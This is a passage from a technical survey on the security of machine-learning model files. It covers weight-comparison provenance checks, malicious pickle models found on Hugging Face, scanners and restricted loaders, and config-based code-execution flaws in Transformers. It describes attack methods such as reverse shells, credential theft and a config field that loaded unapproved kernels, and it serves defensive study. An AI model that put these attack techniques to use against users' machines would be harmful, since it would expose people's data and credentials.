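The second measure in the paper, subspace alignment, compares models that are already known to share a base. It takes the 256 directions in which a matrix has its strongest effect and measures how far they have rotated between the two models. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a set of 52,000 instructions, the score was 0.976. With the full set, it fell to 0.889. The official chat version of Qwen3-4B, which had much more training, scored 0.208 against its base. But compressing a model to four bits per weight, without any training, gave 0.357, so a low score shows that the weights have changed a good deal but doesn't establish that the model was trained extensively.

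### Descent that weights do not show

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student may acquire much of the teacher's ability and style, but it gets none of the teacher's weights, so comparing stored weights cannot detect the link.

Comparing weights can miss a model that supplied training data. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its own much larger model, R1. Chen and colleagues compared the distilled model with the Qwen model and got a Trace score of 0.999. That result is correct, since the distilled model started from Qwen's weights, but the comparison doesn't reveal that it learned to reason from R1's answers.

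Changes to a model's structure also interfere with the comparison, as they did with SOLAR-10.7B, because modelDNA doesn't try to match layers when two models have different numbers of them. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter the weights to weaken these signals, so a "no match" result never proves that two models are independent.

Methods that run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity don't depend on shared weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir plan to add one for distilled models. But these methods can also find similarity between unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with no known descent from one another and found similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. An established method of this type treats models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5, so it would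 not have classed any of these pairs as unrelated. One small Qwen3 model was even slightly closer to a Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674). Replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that models become more alike by learning from similar data.

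## Harmful pickle models found on public hubs

Comparing weights can show where a model came from, but not whether its file is safe to load. The practical risk from pickle files depends on how many of them people download and how many are harmful.

### How much pickle people still download

Kellas and colleagues measured pickle use on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, looking only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The first measurement covered 2,296 repositories, and the last, in March 2025, covered 16,661.

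By then, repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of how different programs read pickle, reports 500 million a month two years earlier. Much of the increase reflects the growth of the hub, since the number of repositories above the threshold rose sevenfold.

About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, so many of these users probably never opened the pickle. The other 400 million or so were from pickle-only repositories. Kellas and colleagues put the pickle-only share at 21%, but they also count 4,553 such repositories, which would be 27% of the total. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

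Nobody has published a repeat of this survey for 2026. The closest thing to an update is *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), compared with 44.9% in the earlier survey.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The newer one leaves out older models that people still download heavily. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle files by their extensions, which can be misleading. When Qin and colleagues checked 10,125 files with suspect extensions, 580 turned out not to need pickle. The drop suggests that makers of new models are moving away from pickle, but it doesn't show how often people download pickle files today. The most popular pickle file in the newer study came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

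### Searches for harmful files

Zhao and colleagues conducted the largest search. Their tool, MalHug, ran for more than three months in 2024 on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. Among 705,991 models, they confirmed 91 malicious ones, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras.

Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 model files and recorded what each one did to the computer. Their tool, which Kellas and colleagues call ModelTracer, led them to 14 malicious files. JFrog, a security company, reports finding around 100 malicious models in its own scans in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, but does not say how many models it scanned.

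Two newer studies also ran the models and watched their behaviour. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, then kept their tool running on Hugging Face until 19 August. They also tested 30,000 models on the hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, and found nothing malicious on either.

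| Search | What it covered | Malicious | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 Hugging Face models, 2024 | 91 | 13 |
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 model files, 2024 | 14 | 108 |
| JFrog | Unknown number of models, 2024 | About 100 | Unknown |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | 23 | 29 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 new Hugging Face models | 41 | 39 |
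| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 Hugging Face models | 105 | 47 |

### Why the counts differ

Some of the variation comes from the denominators. Zhao and colleagues' total includes 133,058 empty repositories and many models in formats that can't run code. Dividing the 76 pickle cases by the 362,589 models they counted in pickle-based formats gives 21 per 100,000 instead of 13. Nine of the 14 files behind Casey and colleagues' high rate contained the same code, so a single uploader may account for most of them.

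A scan of a whole hub misses harmful files that have already been removed, whereas Ali and Case found their 41 models between six hours and 23 days after upload. In 19 of those models, the harmful code ran only when a program used the loaded object. The search in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* stopped after loading, so it would have missed such code.

The biggest source of disagreement is what counts as malicious. Security researchers often upload harmless files to prove that an attack is possible. Zhao and colleagues include such demonstrations in their 91. Casey and colleagues also include them, and their five remaining files did things like listing a folder, printing text or opening a web browser.

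*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* uses a stricter definition of "malicious", under which a file that only prints a message is harmless. It tested the samples that Kellas and colleagues had collected as malicious and relabelled 21 of the 80 usable ones as harmless, 18 of them because they did little more than print a message.

JFrog's report describes the roughly 100 models it found as containing "real, harmful payloads", but attributes most "malicious" payloads to researchers and people seeking rewards for finding flaws. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) quotes an email in which JFrog's researchers called ten of the models "truly malicious", so ten is the better figure for actual attacks.

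Ali and Case list every model they found in the spring, across 41 repositories. Of these repositories, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (for "proof of concept") in their names, and nine came from one account. Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real malware, and two of the 105 they found later. Those four are roughly one in 82,000 of the about 329,000 Hugging Face models.

Even that figure depends on judgement. The names of the two spring cases, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` and `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, suggest they were tests. But one tried to give an outside server control of the computer and the other sent data away, and a harmless demonstration doesn't need to do either.

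### What the searches may have missed

All these counts depend on detectors that miss some files. Ali and Case checked their tool by running four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspecting everything any of them flagged. They confirmed eight malicious models, and their tool had found five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before the harmful code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

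Casey and colleagues inspected a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones. This doesn't rule out a small share of malicious files. If 0.8% of the 12,973 files (roughly 100) had been malicious, a sample of that size would still have contained none about one time in 20. In a later test by Kellas and colleagues, the same tool missed 40 of 84 samples labelled malicious.

Studies that run models also have to leave some out. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* began with 88,789 files and excluded nearly 11,000 because they needed extra software. Ali and Case ran all their tests on Linux, so code written for Windows would have done nothing.

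### What the files did once loaded

The most common serious payload was a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's server and accepts commands from it. Nine of the files in Casey and colleagues' study worked this way. Zhao and colleagues found ten such models from one account, `star23`, which connected to servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The account's pages described the models as for research use and warned people not to download them.

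JFrog investigated a similar model, `baller423/goober2`, whose server address belonged to a South Korean research network. JFrog's researchers connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets to the attacker's server. The model opened a way into the computer, but nobody sent a command during the day the connection lasted.

In February 2025, the security vendor ReversingLabs reported that it had found two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. The uploader had replaced PyTorch's usual zip compression with another kind, and according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the hub's pickle scanner apparently didn't recognise the file as pickle. PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open the files either, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method. Hugging Face removed them within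 24 hours of the company's report.

The pickles in those two models were also damaged. Loading one would have ended in an error message, but only after the harmful code had run, so a file that fails to load may still have run harmful code.

A small file can do more damage by downloading another program. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, also a vendor's account of its own research, describes several PyTorch files from one Hugging Face account that downloaded a second program. In one version, that program was a remote access tool stored in the same repository as the model files. It was built with VShell, a control system originally made for security testers that attackers also use. The tool connected to its operator's server through a relay service that hid the server's location.

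This looks more like preparation for a real attack than a demonstration, because the operator had made an effort to hide. The use of VShell doesn't identify the operator, since modified copies of it circulate widely. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 examined them.

`test-lora-weights` was presented as an adapter for an existing model. When Ali and Case loaded it, it looked up the user's name, the computer's name and the operating system version, and read the list of user accounts. It also collected environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys for other services. It then sent the results to outside servers.

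**Stealing credentials.** One of the models that Ali and Case found after the spring was disguised as a version of Llama. It searched the user's command history, which sometimes contains passwords, and then opened a reverse shell. Zhao and colleagues describe more elaborate code that steals saved passwords and cookies from Chrome. That code was in a dataset-loading script, not a model file, so it isn't one of their 91 models.

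Some of these files were much too small to contain the models they were supposed to hold. `lqc_model` was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. Two of the files Rapid7 examined were 495 bytes each. A reader can spot a mismatch like this on the repository page without downloading anything. A plausible size is little evidence that a file is safe, though, because an attacker can add harmful instructions to a complete working model.

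### Downloads and victims

`lqc_model` had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. Another of their four real cases, `antarge/minilm-finetuned`, had 126 downloads within an hour of upload. These counts don't measure how many computers were infected.

`vellaveto/joblib-scanner-bypass-poc` had the most downloads of the 41 spring models, with 192. Few people looking for a useful model would choose one with that name, so automated scanners, copying services and curious researchers probably account for many of its downloads. They likely also account for many of the downloads an unknown model gets in its first hour online. Thirty-five of the 41 models, including `test-lora-weights`, had no recorded downloads.

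A person who downloads a harmful file may never load it, or may use a restricted loader that blocks the code. But a company that keeps its own copy of a hub can pass one download on to many employees, and victims may not notice an attack.

Users reported that one of the `star23` models was dangerous, and JFrog takes this as a sign that they were victims. They may instead have found the code with a scanner or by looking at the file's contents. None of these searches documents a case in which an attacker took control of a victim's computer.

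Popular repositories are much less risky than new uploads from unknown accounts. In Qin and colleagues' collection of popular models, Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files and labelled 21 of them unsafe. The researchers treated all 21 as harmless in their own tests.

Popular models can still be harmful. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attacker can use a leaked access token to upload files to a respected account, or register a name that a well-known organisation has abandoned. A single harmful file can expose a user's passwords and keys. Removal can also be slow. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 models from the spring search were still online, including `test-lora-weights`, which Hugging Face's scanner had flagged.

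## Scanners and restricted loaders for pickle files

Few people can judge a pickle file by reading its instructions, so most users rely on software. A scanner inspects the file before anyone loads it and reports anything that looks dangerous. A restricted loader opens the file but refuses to run callables outside an approved list. Scanners miss some harmful files and flag some harmless ones, while restricted loaders mostly err by refusing harmless files.

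### Static scanning

A static scanner inspects a model file without loading the model. It first finds the pickle inside the file, which for a modern PyTorch checkpoint means opening the zip archive and reading `data.pkl`. It then lists the pickle's instructions, as `pickletools` does, and collects the name of every callable. Finally, it flags either the names that appear on a denylist of callables known to be dangerous or the names missing from an allowlist of callables known to be safe.

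The one-tensor PyTorch checkpoint refers to three callables, all of which should be on any sensible allowlist for PyTorch. The file that displays "hello" refers to `builtins.print`. An allowlist scanner would probably flag it because model files don't normally print anything, but a denylist scanner might let it pass because `print` is harmless.

Qin and colleagues report that ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist, while Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both. It labelled 2,998 of the popular files in their study "caution", about a third of those it had scanned. Users who see a caution that often are likely to start ignoring it.

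A denylist can't be complete, because Python's packages contain far more functions than anyone can review. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious samples, it missed nine, mostly because those samples used callables that weren't on its list. Researchers have also shown that carefully made files can get past both scanners and restricted loaders.

An allowlist, by contrast, can reject a harmless file because it needs an unusual callable. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, note that the Transformers library's `training_args.bin` files refer to `getattr`, which attackers can misuse. The name alone doesn't show whether a file is misusing it.

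Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, to examine how a file uses each callable. DITTO tracks the pickle machine's stack step by step, without running the risky operations, to work out which arguments each callable would receive. It then checks whether that use makes sense for rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it missed none of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. The malicious set included a type of attack that the team had discovered and designed DITTO to catch, so DITTO may miss some kinds of attack that the team hasn't seen.

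### Dynamic scanning in a sandbox

A dynamic scanner loads the model and records what happens. It has to do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds no private data and can't affect the rest of the computer. The scanner typically watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network.

This approach doesn't depend on the names of callables, so it can detect a harmful function that is missing from every denylist. But the scanner needs rules for which behaviour counts as harmful. ModelTracer, the tool that Casey and colleagues used to search Hugging Face, raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models when Kellas and colleagues tested it. It missed many harmful models because its rules flagged starting new programs, opening network connections and changing file permissions, but not ordinary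 reading and writing of files.

Dynamic scanning also misses code that doesn't run in the sandbox. It suits a model hub or a company with isolated machines better than an individual user. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because they considered it unsafe to run on a local computer.

### SafePickle, a learned detector

SafePickle, published in February 2026, replaces the fixed lists with a classifier that learns from examples. It uses `pickletools` to list a file's instructions and calculates how often each opcode appears:

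$$f_i = \frac{\text{number of times opcode } i \text{ appears}}{\text{total number of instructions}}$$

The pickle of the pair (1, 2) has seven instructions. Two are `BININT1`, so its frequency is 2/7, or about 29%, and each of the other five opcodes has a frequency of 1/7. The classifier uses only these frequencies, not the names of the callables or the order of the instructions, so it can't distinguish a file that calls `print` from one with the same opcodes that runs a system command.

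Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. They labeled the files by converting each pickle into equivalent Python code, without running it, and inspecting that code. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the test files, it caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with 14 of 16 malicious files and 126 of 130 harmless ones, so one more or one fewer detection would change the detection rate by about six points.

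The paper reports an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle and between 7.23% and 62.75% for the other scanners on the same data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

SafePickle's F1 score of 90% isn't comparable with the other scanners' scores. It appears to be the average of one score for detecting malicious files and another for recognising harmless ones, while the other scanners' scores cover malicious files only. SafePickle caught 14 malicious files, missed two and raised four false alarms, which gives an F1 of 28/34, or 82%, for malicious files. It still scores higher than the other scanners, but by less than the paper suggests.

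SafePickle did worse on files from another source. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own data and tested it on the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleBall, the restricted loader that Kellas and colleagues developed, caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 79.8% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless report a higher F1 for SafePickle, 81.22% against 76.09%. These two scores can't both be right if they were calculated with the same formula on the same files, because PickleBall did better on both malicious and harmless files. PickleScan's reported F1 in this test was higher than both, at 86.79%.

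Another result raises doubts about how Ohayon and colleagues ran the other scanners. They report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in both collections, but Kellas and colleagues found that it passed 236 of 252 harmless models in nearly the same data. Ohayon and colleagues may have used different settings or misread the program's output.

SafePickle's random forest took less than a millisecond per file, compared with 44 milliseconds for Fickling and 168 for PickleScan. The paper's figure of 14 seconds for PickleBall is misleading because almost all of that time is spent analysing a library, which happens once rather than for every file. SafePickle also flagged all five files in a small set of real malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. Its speed could make it useful as a first check, but it raises false alarms on unfamiliar files too often to block them automatically.

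### The eBay benchmark

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from eBay, compared the scanners ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit (from the company Promptfoo). It counted missing verdicts separately from wrong ones, because a scanner can look accurate by giving no answer on difficult files.

The team built 170 test files and grouped them into 145 families, each containing one specimen and any renamed copies, so that identical files would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families were malicious and 65 were harmless. The team deliberately did not label the other ten, which were damaged pickles, so 135 families remain for measuring accuracy.

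| Scanner | Malicious families flagged, of 70 | Harmless families flagged, of 65 | Labelled families without a verdict | Median time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 0.96 seconds |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 14.3 seconds |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | 0.06 seconds |

ModelScan classified only 67 of the 135 labelled families (49.6%), but it classified all of those correctly, so its precision, recall and F1 on them were 100%. It failed to finish scanning the other 68, of which 48 were malicious. A company that treated "no warning" as "safe" would have accepted all 48.

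The same company could instead block every file that ModelScan fails to finish scanning. In this benchmark, that rule would have blocked all 70 malicious families and 20 of the 65 harmless ones. ModelAudit also caught all 70 malicious families, but it flagged 60 of the harmless ones. How a company handles unfinished scans can therefore matter as much as which scanner it chooses.

Fickling flagged all 110 families it judged, of which 60 were malicious and 50 harmless. The test therefore gives no evidence that Fickling can tell the two groups apart.

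Adding more scanners didn't help here. ModelScan failed to finish scanning 48 malicious families and 20 harmless ones. ModelAudit flagged all 68, and Fickling also flagged all 48 malicious ones. If a company blocked every file flagged by any of the three scanners, it would get the same result as with ModelAudit alone.

### Why harmless custom objects trigger warnings

Custom objects caused all the false alarms from ModelAudit and Fickling. These are objects whose classes aren't part of Python or a standard library. A pickle doesn't include the source code of such a class, so a scanner that reads only the file can't check what creating the object will do.

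Lan and colleagues distinguish between instructions that could run code, which ModelAudit and Fickling warn about, and actual attacks, which the benchmark's labels record. A warning can therefore be correct about the risk and still count as a false alarm. A bank that accepts only plain state dictionaries might want to block every custom object, but a research group that uses flair or a similar library would find warnings about such objects useless.

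The team made all the files itself, including the malicious ones, which limits what the percentages show. The 50 harmless families for which Fickling returned a verdict are all controls that contain custom objects, so a single cautious rule can account for 50 false alarms. Most PyTorch checkpoints hold ordinary tensors, and ModelAudit passed five of the 15 harmless checkpoint families. The benchmark also covers only one version of each scanner.

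Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan on 706 real pickle models that they considered harmless. Fickling flagged over 99% of those it could scan. ModelScan failed to scan about 30% of the models and flagged 4% of the rest. PickleScan flagged 177 models, or 25%. Nearly all of the 706 models had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and the others were labeled "unsafe", so they were probably harder to scan than average. Still, Fickling's constant warnings and ModelScan's failed scans occur with real models too, not just with eBay's synthetic files.

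### Why most warnings are wrong when attacks are rare

Even a scanner with few false alarms can produce mostly wrong warnings. Take a hypothetical hub with one million pickle files, 100 of them malicious. A scanner catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files. It flags 9,999 harmless files along with the 100 malicious ones, so the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{100}{10{,}099} \approx 1\%$$

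Checking every warning would take about 1,680 hours at ten minutes each, which is most of a working year. A false alarm rate of 0.7%, like DITTO's, would still leave about 7,000 harmless files to check. For half of the warnings to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The hypothetical figure of 100 per million is close to the lowest rate found in searches of Hugging Face. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of the files marked unsafe there are false alarms, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

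The share of warnings that are correct depends on which files are scanned. Suppose the same scanner checks only 1,000 suspicious-looking files, for instance files from new accounts that are far too small for the models they supposedly contain. If 100 of these are malicious, the scanner produces nine false alarms and 92% of its warnings are correct. A warning about an unknown account's 10-kilobyte "language model" therefore deserves much more attention than the same warning about a well-known library's model.

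Users also learn less from a clean result than they might expect. If the scanner missed ten of the 100 malicious files, the risk that an unflagged file is malicious would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. That reduction is useful across a whole hub, but any one user's file was very probably harmless before the scan, and it could still be one of the ten that the scanner missed.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

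A restricted loader checks the name of each callable a file refers to against an allowlist before importing it, so it doesn't have to guess what the file is for. If `print` weren't on the list, the loader would reject the "hello" file with an error before it printed anything.

PyTorch's restricted loader is the `weights_only` option of `torch.load`. Its allowlist covers what a plain state dictionary needs, such as the functions that rebuild tensors and the ordered dictionary that holds them. The option has been on by default since version 2.6. Users can add more callables to the allowlist, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe.

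Kellas and colleagues measured how many models the default list blocks. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories on Hugging Face. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one pickle model needed a callable that wasn't on the list. Together, those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 callables caused all the refusals, many of them from NumPy and Transformers, so adding a few of them to the list might let many of these models load. Each addition would need careful review, though, because a callable that is harmless in one file can be dangerous in another.

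Some libraries avoid the refusals by turning `weights_only` off. Flair's loading function does this because Flair models need callables that aren't on PyTorch's allowlist. Someone who loads a Flair model through the library therefore doesn't get this protection, even with the latest PyTorch, and may not know it.

Ohayon and colleagues argue that restricted loading is riskier than scanning because a restricted loader has to load the file, while a scanner only reads it. This is true of the check itself, but a user who trusts a clean scan then loads the file without restrictions, so a scanner error can do as much damage as a flaw in the loader.

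### Security flaws in `weights_only`

In April 2025, GitHub published an advisory for one such flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which Ji'an Zhou had discovered. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), a copy of the advisory in a public database of software flaws, explains that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` switched on. PyTorch's security documentation had described that setting as safe, so the flaw exposed users who had followed its advice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0, which also turned the option on by default, fixed the flaw.

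Another advisory followed in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the computer's memory through the `weights_only` loader and potentially run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8. An allowlist controls which callables a file can use, but it doesn't protect against programming errors in the loader or in the approved functions.

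Version 2.10.0 fixed the second flaw, so anyone who relies on `weights_only` needs at least that version. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) gives 2.15 as the current release in December 2026. At the end of August, depscope.dev, which collects known bugs in software packages, listed no later flaw in `weights_only`. It also listed an unresolved report about PyTorch 2.10.0's separate loader for `pt2` files, which hold exported models, so the fixes to `weights_only` may not protect someone who opens a `pt2` file.

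### How PickleBall writes a policy for each library

PyTorch's allowlist is the same for every model, although a flair model needs different callables from an image recognition model. PickleBall produces a separate allowlist, or policy, for each library. A user or the library's maintainer runs the analysis on the library's source code before anyone opens an untrusted file:

1. The user specifies the class of object that the library's loading function should return. PickleBall puts this class in a queue.
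2. PickleBall takes a class from the queue and checks whether it has a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle how to rebuild an object.
3. If it has one, PickleBall approves the callable that the method returns, both for importing and for calling. It adds the types of the callable's arguments to the queue.
4. If it doesn't, PickleBall approves the class for importing only. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
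5. PickleBall repeats this until the queue is empty. Each class enters the queue only once, so the process always ends.

In the made-up library that Kellas and colleagues use as an example, the class `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall approves it for importing and queues `Tensor` for analysis. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name. PickleBall approves that function for importing and calling. The file name is plain text, which needs no callable, so the analysis ends there. The resulting policy allows two imports and one call.

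When somebody loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the policy. If the file refers to a callable that isn't approved for importing, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and continues loading. An error occurs only if something tries to use the placeholder, so some models can work even if they refer to callables the policy doesn't approve. For example, twelve flair models contained leftover training information that the analysis hadn't predicted, but they still worked because nothing needed it.

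The policy's separate list for calls is stricter than its list for imports. For flair, PickleBall approved 1,186 callables for importing but only 62 for calling. The flair models in the test imported 34 and called six.

### What PickleBall's tests found

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious samples, two of which they made themselves. They counted a harmless model as working only if it gave the same output with PickleBall as without it.

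| Tool | Malicious samples stopped or flagged, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) of the harmless models and blocked every malicious one. A later study reclassified some of the malicious samples as harmless demonstrations. This matters less for a loader than for a scanner, because a loader should block calls that loading a model doesn't require, such as printing a message, even if they are harmless.

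The 95 models that `weights_only` blocked came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the image recognition library YOLO. `weights_only` loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 but failed to load two models from another library that `weights_only` had accepted. The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of models, since 51 of the 252 came from the newer YOLO library. They therefore don't show how well either loader would work across the whole hub.

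YOLO models also account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Many of these files use inconsistent names for the same class. For example, the policy allowed `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the file referenced `models.common.Conv`. A maintainer who knows the library could probably fix such cases by hand.

Analysing a library took between 9 and 30 seconds. Loading took 2.62% longer on average than with ordinary pickle, but the comparison used the slower Python version of pickle. Most programs use the faster C version, so the slowdown in practice may be larger.

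An attacker might still cause harm under PickleBall by combining approved callables or giving them unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but can't rule one out. A policy may also approve too much or too little, because Python lets programs change objects in ways that no analysis of the source code can fully predict. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes before the tool could analyse them, and a library needs a new policy when its code changes.

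Ohayon and colleagues add that PickleBall trusts the library, so it could approve an attacker's functions if the attacker had altered the library's source code. This is a fair point, but such a library could run harmful code as soon as somebody imported it, before loading any model file. PickleBall derives its policies from source code and was only tested on models already known to be harmless, so their other objection, that it depends on those models, is mistaken.

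### Converting to safetensors instead

Converting a model to safetensors avoids having to judge which callables are safe. Someone loads the pickle once, extracts the tensors and saves them in a file that can't contain instructions. Loading the new file can't trigger a pickle attack, whichever scanner or PyTorch version the user has.

Converting the file still requires opening the pickle. The safest way is to load it with `weights_only` in a current version of PyTorch, which works for most state dictionaries. If the loader rejects the file, the conversion should be done on an isolated machine. Isolation protects the computer, but code in the pickle could still change the weights before the converter saves them.

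Conversion also loses everything that isn't a tensor. A state dictionary converts without loss, but if a flair model contains complete Python objects, its developers would have to move the settings and vocabulary into other files and write code to rebuild the objects. The models that most need an alternative to `weights_only` are therefore often the hardest to convert, and PickleBall is most useful for these.

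Pickle files also keep appearing next to converted models. Kellas and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 came with a pickle copy as a backup, and that people who fine-tuned newer models released in safetensors often also uploaded a pickle of their training settings. Ohayon and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million new pickle files on Hugging Face over half a year, compared with about 900,000 new safetensors files. Those totals don't show how many models exist only as pickles, because one repository can hold many files. A maker who has checked that the safetensors version works can remove the pickle copy from the current version of the repository so nobody loads it by mistake.

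## How files without pickle can still cause harm

Converting a model to safetensors removes the pickle instructions, but the software that loads the model still acts on other text in the repository. It reads the settings to choose which code to use, decodes metadata, and runs the chat template on every conversation. Even if the format itself cannot run code, something the uploader wrote can therefore cause the programs around it to run code or change how the model behaves. The flaws in Keras's safe mode were of this kind.

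### Settings that name code

Transformers contains code for many architectures, and `config.json` normally only has to name one of them. For a new architecture, an uploader can put Python files in the repository and add a field named `auto_map`. This field links one of the library's general loading classes to a class in those files:

```
"auto_map": {"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"}
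```

When someone loads this model to generate text, Transformers imports `modeling_example.py` and creates an `ExampleModel` object. The import alone can run harmful code before the library reads any weights, even if the weights are in a valid safetensors file.

The `trust_remote_code` option is off by default, and loading then stops with an error if the model needs Python code from its repository. A user who turns the option on agrees to run whatever code the repository contains. It is best to read the files first and then pin the revision, so that the library downloads that exact version each time. Without a pinned revision, a later load can fetch code the user has never read.

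Some attackers ask the user to run a script. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which carried a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys, but only after the user started one of two scripts. The repository had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though nobody knows how many people ran a script.

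### The Transformers flaw that bypassed `trust_remote_code`

Pluto Security found a way to run code on a user's computer even when `trust_remote_code` was off. The attack, which exploited the flaw CVE-2026-4372, combined two features of Transformers and needed one extra field in `config.json`.

Transformers copied every field from `config.json` into its own settings, including internal fields that uploaders were not supposed to set. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for the attention calculation. Since March 2025, developers have been able to publish faster versions of that code, called kernels, as Python packages on Hugging Face. If the internal field contained the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded the package and imported it without the user's approval.

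Hugging Face's developers had recognized part of the danger. When Transformers read a configuration, it reset the public version of the field but not the internal version, `_attn_implementation_internal`. It removed the internal field when it saved a configuration, so files it saved shouldn't contain that field, and a downloaded configuration that does is suspicious.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security says the flaw affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that also have the optional `kernels` package. The narrower range is better supported because Pluto Security traces the vulnerable code to a specific change in August 2025.

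It is less clear how many computers were exposed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, less than 1% as many. It argues that requiring `kernels` concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because companies with powerful graphics processors are the most likely to install the package. Those companies are attractive targets, but the requirement must also have protected most users. Hugging Face rated the severity at 7.8 out of 10, while Pluto Security had proposed 9.6.

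Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the first report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line about kernels, without a severity rating. The public CVE entry followed on 24 May, so for 81 days users had little reason to treat the update as urgent. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

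The fix blocks two internal fields by name and requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields instead. The kernel requirement is the more reliable half of the fix because it applies when the code is loaded, regardless of how the kernel's name was supplied.

### Three flaws in diffusers

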